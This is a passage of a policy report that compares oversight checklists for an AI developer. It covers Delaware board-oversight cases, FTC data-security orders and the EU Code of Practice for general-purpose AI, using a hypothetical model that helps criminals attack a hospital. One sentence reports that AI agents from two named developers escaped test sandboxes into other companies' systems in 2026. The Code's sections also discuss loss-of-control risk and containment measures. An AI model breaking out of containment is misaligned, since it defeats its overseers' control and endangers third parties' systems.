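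In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court made the claim somewhat easier to bring. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and in 2015 the company recalled all its products. The lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit because he had shown only that the reporting system worked badly, not that there was none. The Supreme Court disagreed and looked for a system at the level of the board. According to JD Supra, it noted that the directors had:

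- no committee for food safety
- no regular process for managers to tell them about food-safety risks
- no schedule for discussing those risks

Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was critical to its business. The company had followed some of the rules for food makers, but the court did not accept this as evidence that the board itself was monitoring safety.

The shareholder still had to prove all this at the trial in February and March 2026. An executive testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further tests and sold the products (Kay, 2026, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*). The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, described monthly board meetings with detailed minutes and said that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports (Kay, 2026, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety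 Practices*). No judgment is known so far. Just after the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win.

A similar claim against Meta's directors had gone to trial in July 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, although Bloomberg Law called the Blue Bell trial the first of its kind. The parties in the Meta case settled for $190 million. Directors of the drug distributor Cencora, accused of ignoring suspiciously large opioid shipments, settled for $111 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Settlements this large are a serious cost for companies and their insurers, even if no director ever loses at trial.

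### Boeing's two cases

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's shareholders claimed that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and had no procedure that required managers to report on it. In 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Court of Chancery, applied *Marchand* and let the main claim against the directors continue. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which *Duty of Oversight* (2026) ranks among the largest settlements of a derivative suit.

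The second case began after a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft over Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. By then the board had a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and a new safety organisation reported to it (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). Shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings. Zurn dismissed the case for good on 13 August 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) explains that the board had set up robust reporting mechanisms and used its business judgment in responding to the risks.

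The same judge heard both cases against the same company, so they are unusually easy to compare. The directors' new procedures protected them in court but did not prevent another serious safety failure.

### Paperwork, and the prosecutors' reply

The second Boeing case counts against the hope that these lists make companies safer. Critics often say that compliance programmes turn into paperwork, with a company hiring compliance officers, holding training sessions and keeping minutes but otherwise carrying on as before. The Commission's own data partly support this criticism. Of the 11 organisations whose programmes earned the credit, seven also had their scores raised because managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it.

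Prosecutors have tried to address this criticism. The Justice Department announced in 1999 that it would consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, and in 2017 it began publishing the questions its prosecutors ask. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), the fifth version, has three main questions: is the programme well designed, does it have enough resources and authority to function, and does it work in practice? The more detailed topics under these questions draw on the seven elements.

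The third question is the right one to ask, but outsiders can rarely see how prosecutors answer it, because prosecutors do not have to explain publicly why they did not prosecute a company. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a programme that exists mainly on paper would fail the prosecutors' test.

The September 2024 version also added questions on AI. Prosecutors now ask whether a company has considered the risks of the AI it uses and taken enough steps to reduce them, according to Pillsbury's *DOJ Debuts Updates to Its Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. The guidance is not legally binding, and it concerns the company's own compliance with criminal law, so a developer could answer the AI questions well and still release a model that other people use for crime.

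### What the board of an AI developer would have to show

Suppose the developer whose model helped criminals break into a hospital loses customers and pays large damages, and its shareholders sue the directors. A company that sells only AI models resembles Blue Bell, in that one kind of safety failure could threaten its whole business. Under *Marchand* and the first Boeing case, the directors would want to show that:

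- a committee, or the full board, was responsible for the safety of the company's models
- the board discussed it on a regular schedule, and the minutes record this
- managers had to report important test results and incidents to the board, including bad ones
- the board responded when a report warned of serious danger

A published safety framework would not be enough if the board never checked whether the company followed it. A board committee, which companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026, would be weak evidence if it existed only on paper. If outside evaluators reported a dangerous flaw and the directors knowingly ignored the report, shareholders could bring the second kind of claim. But if the directors discussed the flaw, approved extra safeguards and released the model, they could rely on the second Boeing case even if the safeguards failed. The duty is mainly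 to stay informed and respond in good faith, and it leaves directors a great deal of freedom to take risks.

All this is a prediction. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, and no such judgment is known since. It adds that AI systems often work as black boxes, which makes it harder to monitor them and to find out afterwards what went wrong. If directors never asked for test results, it would be a poor excuse to say that nobody could have given them a reliable warning.

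The directors' best argument may be that they broke no law. Delaware courts have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking bad business risks. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the danger in subprime mortgages. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed safety regulation, whereas few laws specify how an AI developer must test a model. California's SB 53 weakens this argument, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now also breaks a statute.

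A company can also move its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, where the law presumes that directors act in good faith and shareholders have to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

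## The Federal Trade Commission's data-security orders

The FTC used its one-sentence ban on unfair or deceptive practices to bring dozens of cases against companies that had failed to protect personal data, and only later published a list of what a careful company does. The Sentencing Commission, by contrast, wrote its criteria before judges and prosecutors applied them.

Congress deliberately left the word "unfair" vague in the FTC Act of 1914 so that the agency could work out its meaning case by case, as Judge Tjoflat recounts in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). A 1938 amendment made clear that the agency could protect consumers as well as competitors. In 1978 the agency tried to ban all advertising to children as immoral, and Congress responded in part by refusing funding, which shut the agency down for several days. The agency then adopted a narrower test, which Congress later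 put into the statute. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

### From broken promises to poor security

The FTC's early cases relied on the ban on deception. In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly emailed people who had signed up for reminders about its antidepressant Prozac and put all 669 addresses in the "To" line. Lilly had promised to protect their privacy. In a case settled in 2002, the FTC alleged that this promise was deceptive because the company lacked the training and checks to keep it. Among other things, nobody had tested the email program internally before using it.

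From 2005 the FTC also argued that unreasonable security was unfair whatever the company had told the public, according to the digital-rights group CDT (2017). BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain, settled such a case that year. The FTC alleged that BJ's had kept customers' card data for up to 30 days after a sale, against bank rules and for no business reason, and that hackers had stolen the data to make counterfeit cards.

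### The ten lessons of 2015

By 2015 the FTC had brought 54 data-security actions, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission Issues “Start with Security” Guidance*. On 30 June that year, it condensed them into ten lessons for businesses in *Start with Security*. The guide names the companies behind each lesson, so readers can trace most of the advice to a particular alleged failure.

The advice to "control access to data sensibly" comes partly from a case against Twitter, which had allegedly given almost all its employees administrative control of its system, including the ability to reset users' passwords, read private tweets and send tweets in users' names. The FTC recommends giving such access only to staff whose jobs require it.

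"Require secure passwords and authentication" draws on the same case. The FTC alleged that Twitter let staff use dictionary words as administrative passwords and did not lock accounts after repeated failed logins. A lockout requirement is a much better checklist item than "sensible" access because an outsider can check it in a minute.

"Apply sound security practices when developing new products" is the closest of the ten lessons to pre-deployment diligence for AI. TRENDnet sold cameras with a setting meant to keep the video feed private, but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested it, and hundreds of "private" feeds were open to the public. Snapchat advertised messages that would "disappear forever", although users could recover its video files with ordinary software. The clothing company Guess? had allegedly not checked its website for a well-known weakness that let hackers reach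 customers' card details. The FTC concluded from such cases that companies should verify that a safety feature works before advertising it, and should test for well-known attacks.

Later editions keep the ten headings but replace many of the cases. The web edition of the FTC's *Start with security* draws on more than 80 actions, including newer ones such as Uber and Equifax. It also shows how a new danger gets added to the list. When thieves tampered with card readers at Dollar Tree, a discount chain, FTC staff closed the investigation, partly because the type of attack was new. The guide adds that such attacks are now common and that businesses should take reasonable steps against them, so a company that later left its card readers unprotected probably could not count on the same leniency.

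The guide is not binding. In it, the FTC concedes that the cases are settlements, that no court has made findings in them, and that each order applies only to the company it names. Yet the day after publication, Hoar (2015), in *Lessons from FTC Enforcement Actions*, told clients of his law firm that the guide outlined a general "standard of care". *Elledge* gives some support to that reading, since the playground guidelines did not bind the school either.

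### How a consent order works

A consent order is a binding settlement between a company and a regulator, with penalties for breaking it. The FTC's staff investigate, draft a complaint and show it to the company. The company can then accept an order, usually without admitting or denying the allegations, and give up its right to appeal. The commissioners vote on the settlement and need only "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, so the FTC doesn't have to prove its allegations.

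For years the security orders had nearly the same terms. The order the FTC imposed on LabMD, a small medical laboratory, in 2016 followed the pattern, although LabMD had fought the case instead of settling. The company had to:

- name an employee to be accountable for security
- assess the risks to personal information
- put reasonable safeguards in place and test or monitor them regularly
- choose contractors who could protect the data, and bind them by contract to do so
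- adjust the programme in light of the results

An independent professional had to assess LabMD's security programme after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, and certify that it worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the data was safe. LabMD had to send the first report to the FTC and keep the later ones in case the agency asked for them. The company also had to give a copy of the order to every director and manager.

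The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban, so the order matters mainly because violating it can lead to fines. In 2018 a court could impose up to $41,484 for each violation of an order, or for each day that a violation continued. A single violation that lasted a year could therefore cost about $15 million.

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting it become public. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. The order barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through a quiz app. PwC, the accounting firm that carried out the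 assessments, had found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned of the transfer in 2015.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. At the 2018 maximum penalty per violation, that corresponds to roughly 120,000 violations. Facebook had more than two billion users, so the maximum total was far higher if each misled user counted as a separate violation. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak. The settlement's new order required Facebook to create a privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. The penalty shows that breaking an order can be very expensive, but for years PwC's outside assessments had given the FTC no reason to act.

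### A common law made of settlements

Common law is the body of rules that judges build up case by case, following earlier decisions. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that the FTC's settlements work in a similar way, although hardly any of the cases reached a judge. The agency publishes its complaints and orders, privacy lawyers study them to advise clients, and the agency tends to stay consistent with its past decisions. At first it held companies to their own promises, and over time it began to expect certain precautions from every company. Solove and Hartzog accept that "reasonable" security starts out vague, but so does reasonable care in negligence law, and new cases make both standards more definite.

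This is a persuasive description of how companies behave, and CDT also credited the cases with establishing a baseline for data security. The analogy is weaker as an account of the rules' authority. A company may settle a doubtful case when fighting it would cost more than complying, so an order shows what one company was willing to accept, which may differ from what the law requires. A settlement also doesn't bind the FTC in the next case, whereas a precedent binds lower courts until a higher court or the legislature changes it.

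Companies also object that settlements give them poor notice. A typical FTC complaint lists many failures that "taken together" made security unreasonable, so a reader can't tell whether any one of them would have been enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief supporting LabMD, summarised in its *LabMD, Inc. v. FTC*, that the FTC was bypassing the legislature by making rules through enforcement actions.

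### Two companies that went to court

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC said they had taken card data from more than 619,000 customers. Unlike most companies, Wyndham fought the FTC, arguing that it had never had fair notice of the security measures the law required. The Constitution guarantees such notice before the government punishes anyone.

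The appeal court rejected the argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp*, in an opinion by Ambro (2015). Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* explains that Wyndham was entitled to notice of the statute's general standard but not of specific practices. The statute was "far from precise", but companies could expect from it a comparison of costs and benefits, including the probability and size of the harm to consumers. This is close to Hand's comparison in *Carroll Towing*. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might apply the statute to its conduct, as it easily can after being hacked twice.

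The judges agreed with Wyndham that consent orders, in which companies admit nothing and agree to future measures, had been of little use to it for learning what the statute required. They considered complaints more useful, because a company with similar practices could see from them that the commissioners might object to its own. A developer reading FTC cases should therefore pay at least as much attention to the alleged failures as to the remedies. Wyndham settled later that year, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

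LabMD was more successful, although it had gone out of business by then. Its billing manager had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, against company policy, and was unknowingly sharing a file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people. A security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 the FTC got the file through Tiversa. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because nobody had shown that consumers were likely to be injured. The commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

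Two years later the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the order. The court called it "unenforceable", though commentators sometimes describe it as void for vagueness. The judges objected that the order threatened penalties without specifying what the company had to do. They left the statute intact and assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice.

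Tjoflat explained the problem with an imaginary hearing in which the FTC complains that LabMD has left out a security measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury could choose between them. Here the FTC must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, and it would lose because nothing in the order would help the judge decide which expert is right. If the judge required x anyway, he would be rewriting the order at the hearing. The FTC could then return for y and z, until the court was in effect running the company.

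The opinion also describes an order that would probably have been upheld. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, and an outsider could have checked whether LabMD had complied.

*Wyndham* and *LabMD* are compatible because the FTC may sue under a vague statute but can get penalties for breaking an order only if the order is specific. *LabMD* did not cancel the existing consent orders, and companies that settle give up the right to challenge theirs. But most of those orders were worded similarly to the one in *LabMD* (Debevoise, *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal*, 2018), so the FTC could no longer be sure of enforcing them.

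### More specific orders

In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, announced that the agency had made its data-security orders more specific, partly because of *LabMD*. The new orders also gave assessors and senior managers more responsibility. The change is clear from comparing the LabMD order with the FTC's *Decision and Order* that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted in December 2023.

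| Subject | LabMD, 2016 | Rite Aid, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "Reasonable safeguards" against the risks the company identifies | Phishing-resistant logins with more than a password, encryption of listed types of data, monitoring of all networks |
| Testing | "Regular testing or monitoring" | Scans for weaknesses every four months and a staged break-in every year, with extra tests after larger data breaches |
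| Outside assessor | A qualified independent professional | A professional the FTC approves, who may not rely mainly on managers' word and must report the hours worked |
| Senior management | Receives a copy of the order | The chief executive certifies compliance every year, and the board receives the written programme |

The rule about managers' word addresses the kind of weakness that PwC's reports on Facebook had exposed. Part of the difference between the two orders, though, comes from Rite Aid's size and history rather than from *LabMD*. Rite Aid was a large chain, and the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier security order from 2010, for example by assessing many contractors orally and keeping no supporting documents. The newer order still contains words such as "timely" and "sufficient", but a judge would have less trouble with them because most of the duties around them come with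 a number or a named technique.

### Rite Aid's testing duties

The same settlement extended the method to artificial intelligence. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, some with people added to the database over incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked its two suppliers whether they had.

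Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition in its stores for five years, and to delete the images it had collected along with any models or algorithms derived from them. Before using any other automated system that analyses customers' biometric data, such as their voices or gait, it has to:

1. Assess the risks to customers in writing, including how the system's makers trained it and whether the training data resembles the data it will meet in the stores.
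2. Test the system before deployment and at least once a year afterwards, using people who have agreed to take part.
3. Run the tests under conditions that closely match actual use, including the equipment and the role of the staff.
4. Measure how often the system is wrong, and check its results against other evidence, such as identity documents.
5. Find out what causes the errors.
6. Measure whether error rates differ by race, sex, age or disability.
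7. Keep the system out of use if there is no reliable scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate, or if it poses a substantial risk to customers that Rite Aid cannot promptly remove.

Most of these duties correspond to a failure described in the complaint. The company must now test before deployment, which it had not done, and document whether each result was right, because it had not tracked false matches. *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) quotes a statement by Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who approved the order, calling it "a baseline" for the industry.

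Rite Aid had bought its system from suppliers, so the order is a better example for companies that use AI than for those that develop it. But the third duty would suit a frontier model well, because tests would not match actual use if the developer left out the tools and internet access that customers will get. The seventh duty would be harder to transfer, because scientists have established ways to measure how often a system misidentifies a face but agree much less about how to show that a model won't help someone break into a hospital. The order is very detailed, but it sets no maximum error rate, so the hardest decision, how many errors to accept, is still a matter of judgement.

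### An order that disappeared

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature could flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering such a service. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action*. The agency's main reasons were that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation without helping consumers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review all its final orders for such burdens.

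The change of leadership explains the reversal better than any new evidence about Rytr. The original case had passed by three votes to two, with Andrew Ferguson voting against it. By December 2025 he chaired the FTC. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that he and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members left on the five-seat commission. The two vacated the order with Rytr's agreement, so nobody had a reason to defend it in court. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the agency's rules let it reopen a final order whenever the public interest or changed conditions justify doing so.

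The case is weaker evidence that the security list is shrinking. Rytr's order banned a product feature and contained no testing programme like Rite Aid's. The FTC still had the ten lessons online in July 2026 and was itself investigating AI developers by that September. It is not known to have withdrawn the Rite Aid order. But the instruction to review orders also covers Rite Aid's, and the three commissioners who approved that order have all left.

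## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union wrote its list for frontier models mostly before the failures it was meant to prevent, whereas the FTC published its ten lessons after dozens of companies had failed to protect people's data. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, invokes the precautionary principle for dangers that scientists cannot yet fully assess. It is also backed by a statute, the AI Act of 2024, which sets a few broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The Code describes one way of meeting those duties.

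### What the Act requires and what signing adds

Under Article 53 of the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, pass information to authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties as evaluating the models, trying to make them misbehave, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

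These duties are not much more specific than "reasonable care". Legislators added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that formal standard-setting was too slow for the Act's timetable. Article 56 therefore provides for a code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists.

A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the AI Office promised to treat signatories that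 initially fell short as acting in good faith, and to help rather than punish them.

A company that signs the Code can still be found in breach of the law. The safety chapter says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), although Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code meets the law.

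A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as one that does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says only that such a company must demonstrate compliance "through other means", so it has to make its own case that its measures satisfy Articles 53 and 55.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code. If a signatory skips an item, the legal question is whether Article 55 required that step or an equivalent one. Like the playground guidelines in *Elledge*, the Code is evidence but not law. It is stronger evidence, though, because the Commission, which enforces the Act, has formally confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply.

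### Three drafts and a final text

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting in autumn 2024. Thirteen of them wrote the Code, with contributions from more than 1,000 parties, including companies, researchers and rights holders, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups. One handled transparency and copyright, and the other three handled systemic risk: how to assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures.

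The drafting was rushed. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, and participants had until 15 January to comment. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) acknowledges that there had not been time to deal fully with the comments on the first. A third draft followed in March. The final version was due in May but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect.

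The Commission and the developers both had leverage. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the Commission could have imposed common rules if the Code had been late or inadequate. Several large developers had said they would not sign an earlier draft, and a voluntary code would have been of little use without their signatures.

Some of the wording changed considerably:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text |
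|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | "Sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" (first draft) | Qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |
| Website owners' refusals to have their work used for training | "Best efforts" to respect machine-readable refusals (third draft) | Signatories must respect them if they follow an industry standard or are widely used |
| Performance indicators | Dropped in the third draft, which sharpened the reporting duties instead | None |
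| Commitments on safety and security | 16 (third draft) | 10 |

The Decoder quoted the first draft's sentence on outside testing. The final version is weaker because of its exceptions, but it is easier to check because it defines who counts as independent and what evaluators should receive. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out the copyright change, which went against the developers. Losing the indicators probably mattered more for a checklist, because they would have given outsiders something to measure. The drop from 16 commitments to 10 proves little, since drafters can merge commitments without removing duties.

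IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that CCIA, a technology industry group, found the final text too prescriptive and thought it went beyond the Act. Members of the European Parliament complained instead that it narrowed the Act, and that developers had seen the final draft while Parliament was not consulted.

### The release sequence

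Suppose the developer whose model later helps criminals break into a hospital has signed the Code and wants to sell the model in Europe. Under the Code's safety chapter, the developer goes through eight steps, each of which produces a written record.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | A numbered version with a log of changes, which the AI Office receives without redactions |
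| Risk identification | A list of risks and a description of how the company chose them |
| Evaluation | All relevant results, the scoring methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Comparison with acceptance criteria | A justification for going ahead, with the safety margin and the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| Safeguards | A description of each safeguard, its limits, and reasons for departing from the listed security measures |
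| Outside evaluation | Any available evaluators' reports, or a justification for not using evaluators |
| Model Report | One document for the AI Office that brings together the evidence from the previous steps |
| Serious incidents | Initial, intermediate and final reports, with records kept for at least five years |

The developer has to finish its framework at least two weeks before the release. The framework sets risk tiers and the safeguards for each, and estimates when a future model will reach a higher tier than any of the developer's existing models. At least once a year, the developer also has to assess whether it followed the framework, listing any failures and the reasons for them. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not promised to give a regulator such an assessment.

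The company must assess every model for four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks itself. It then writes scenarios for each risk, such as criminals with little training using the model to attack a hospital.

For evaluations, testers should be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and should give the model the tools customers are expected to have. They need access, if appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they need enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests, twice the two-week delay in the earlier example based on Hand's formula.

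The developer compares the results with its tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. The Code contains no tiers, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might look like. A model enters METR's cyberattack tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that could stop most attackers from stealing it. The company would also have to check customers' identities before selling access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR says that these safeguards may not be sufficient and that other companies are free to choose different tiers.

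If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Some companies' own frameworks had no rule for stopping, but every signatory of this chapter accepts one.

The security measures are the most specific part of the chapter. A company must plan for an attack by a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include 256-bit encryption of stored models, a check at least every six months on who has access, and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to stop models from copying themselves elsewhere. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other companies' systems, so an outsider who confirms only that a company uses a sandbox does not know whether it works.

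### When a company can skip outside evaluation

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the model's benchmark scores must be essentially no higher than the reference model's, and there must be no other known difference that would make it materially riskier. A model that never went through the full process can still serve as a reference if it came out before the Code and nobody has good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer can hardly use the exception for its most capable new model, because that model's scores will normally be higher than the reference model's.

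The second exception applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The search leaves a record, but the developer runs it and might find nobody if it offers unattractive terms.

Outside evaluators may not learn much even if a company appoints them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that these evaluators often have limited access, information and time, and criticise the Code for demanding "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. The criticism is only partly fair, because the Code lists several kinds of access, such as access to the model's written reasoning and internal activity, and gives the 20-day example. But a company has to provide most of this access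 only "as appropriate", and the evaluator has no right to insist on a particular kind.

### The Model Report and incident deadlines

A company has to send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, but the company still has to give its reasons for releasing the model in an interim report. It does not need the office's approval to release the model. For its most capable models, the company usually has to update the report at least every six months.

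The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only when, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. In most cases, then, the AI Office is the only outside body that can verify the whole checklist.

After a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
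- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law

A break-in at a hospital would require a report within five days, or within two if it caused lasting disruption to the hospital's operations. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

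All four periods begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Monitoring is therefore important, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed its model doing. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, does not by itself require an incident report, but it can oblige the company to reassess its framework or update its Model Report.

### Signatories and refusals

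In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Its April list had 28. Eight names had disappeared by September and one had been added. None of the eight was a well-known developer of frontier models, and the list includes no explanation for the changes.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It still has to comply with the Act on transparency and copyright, by other means.

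Meta refused to sign at all, although it had joined the Seoul commitments. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers did not sign either.

Kaplan's argument is hard to accept as it stands. A voluntary code cannot add to Meta's legal duties, and by refusing to sign, Meta gave up the official guidance on how to meet them. But refusing may also have helped Meta. A signatory gives the AI Office a detailed list of promises to compare with its conduct, while a company that has not signed can choose which measures to defend.

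Others can still use the list to judge developers that have not signed the Code. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compares the Code's rules on outside evaluation with the practices of eight developers. Four of the eight (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had not signed the Code.

It is less clear whether the Code will change how companies build models for the rest of the world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes two opposing views. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe, so the rules need not spread. The second is that most of the Code's safety measures affect the model itself, and a separate European version would cost too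 much. The second view is more convincing for tests and security, since a company that has tested a model for Europe has tested it for everybody. It is weaker for the Model Report and the incident deadlines, which a company can easily confine to Europe. Other governments have not imposed similar duties so far. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the study, which leaves out the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

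### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. In May 2026 it held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the company's Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI volunteered access to a new model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies' goodwill.

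Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective steps. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can, in extreme cases, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

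The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under California's law. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

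The AI Office used its new powers for the first time on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48 links the figure of 30 to the safety questions, but Mondaq's account is more detailed. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough.

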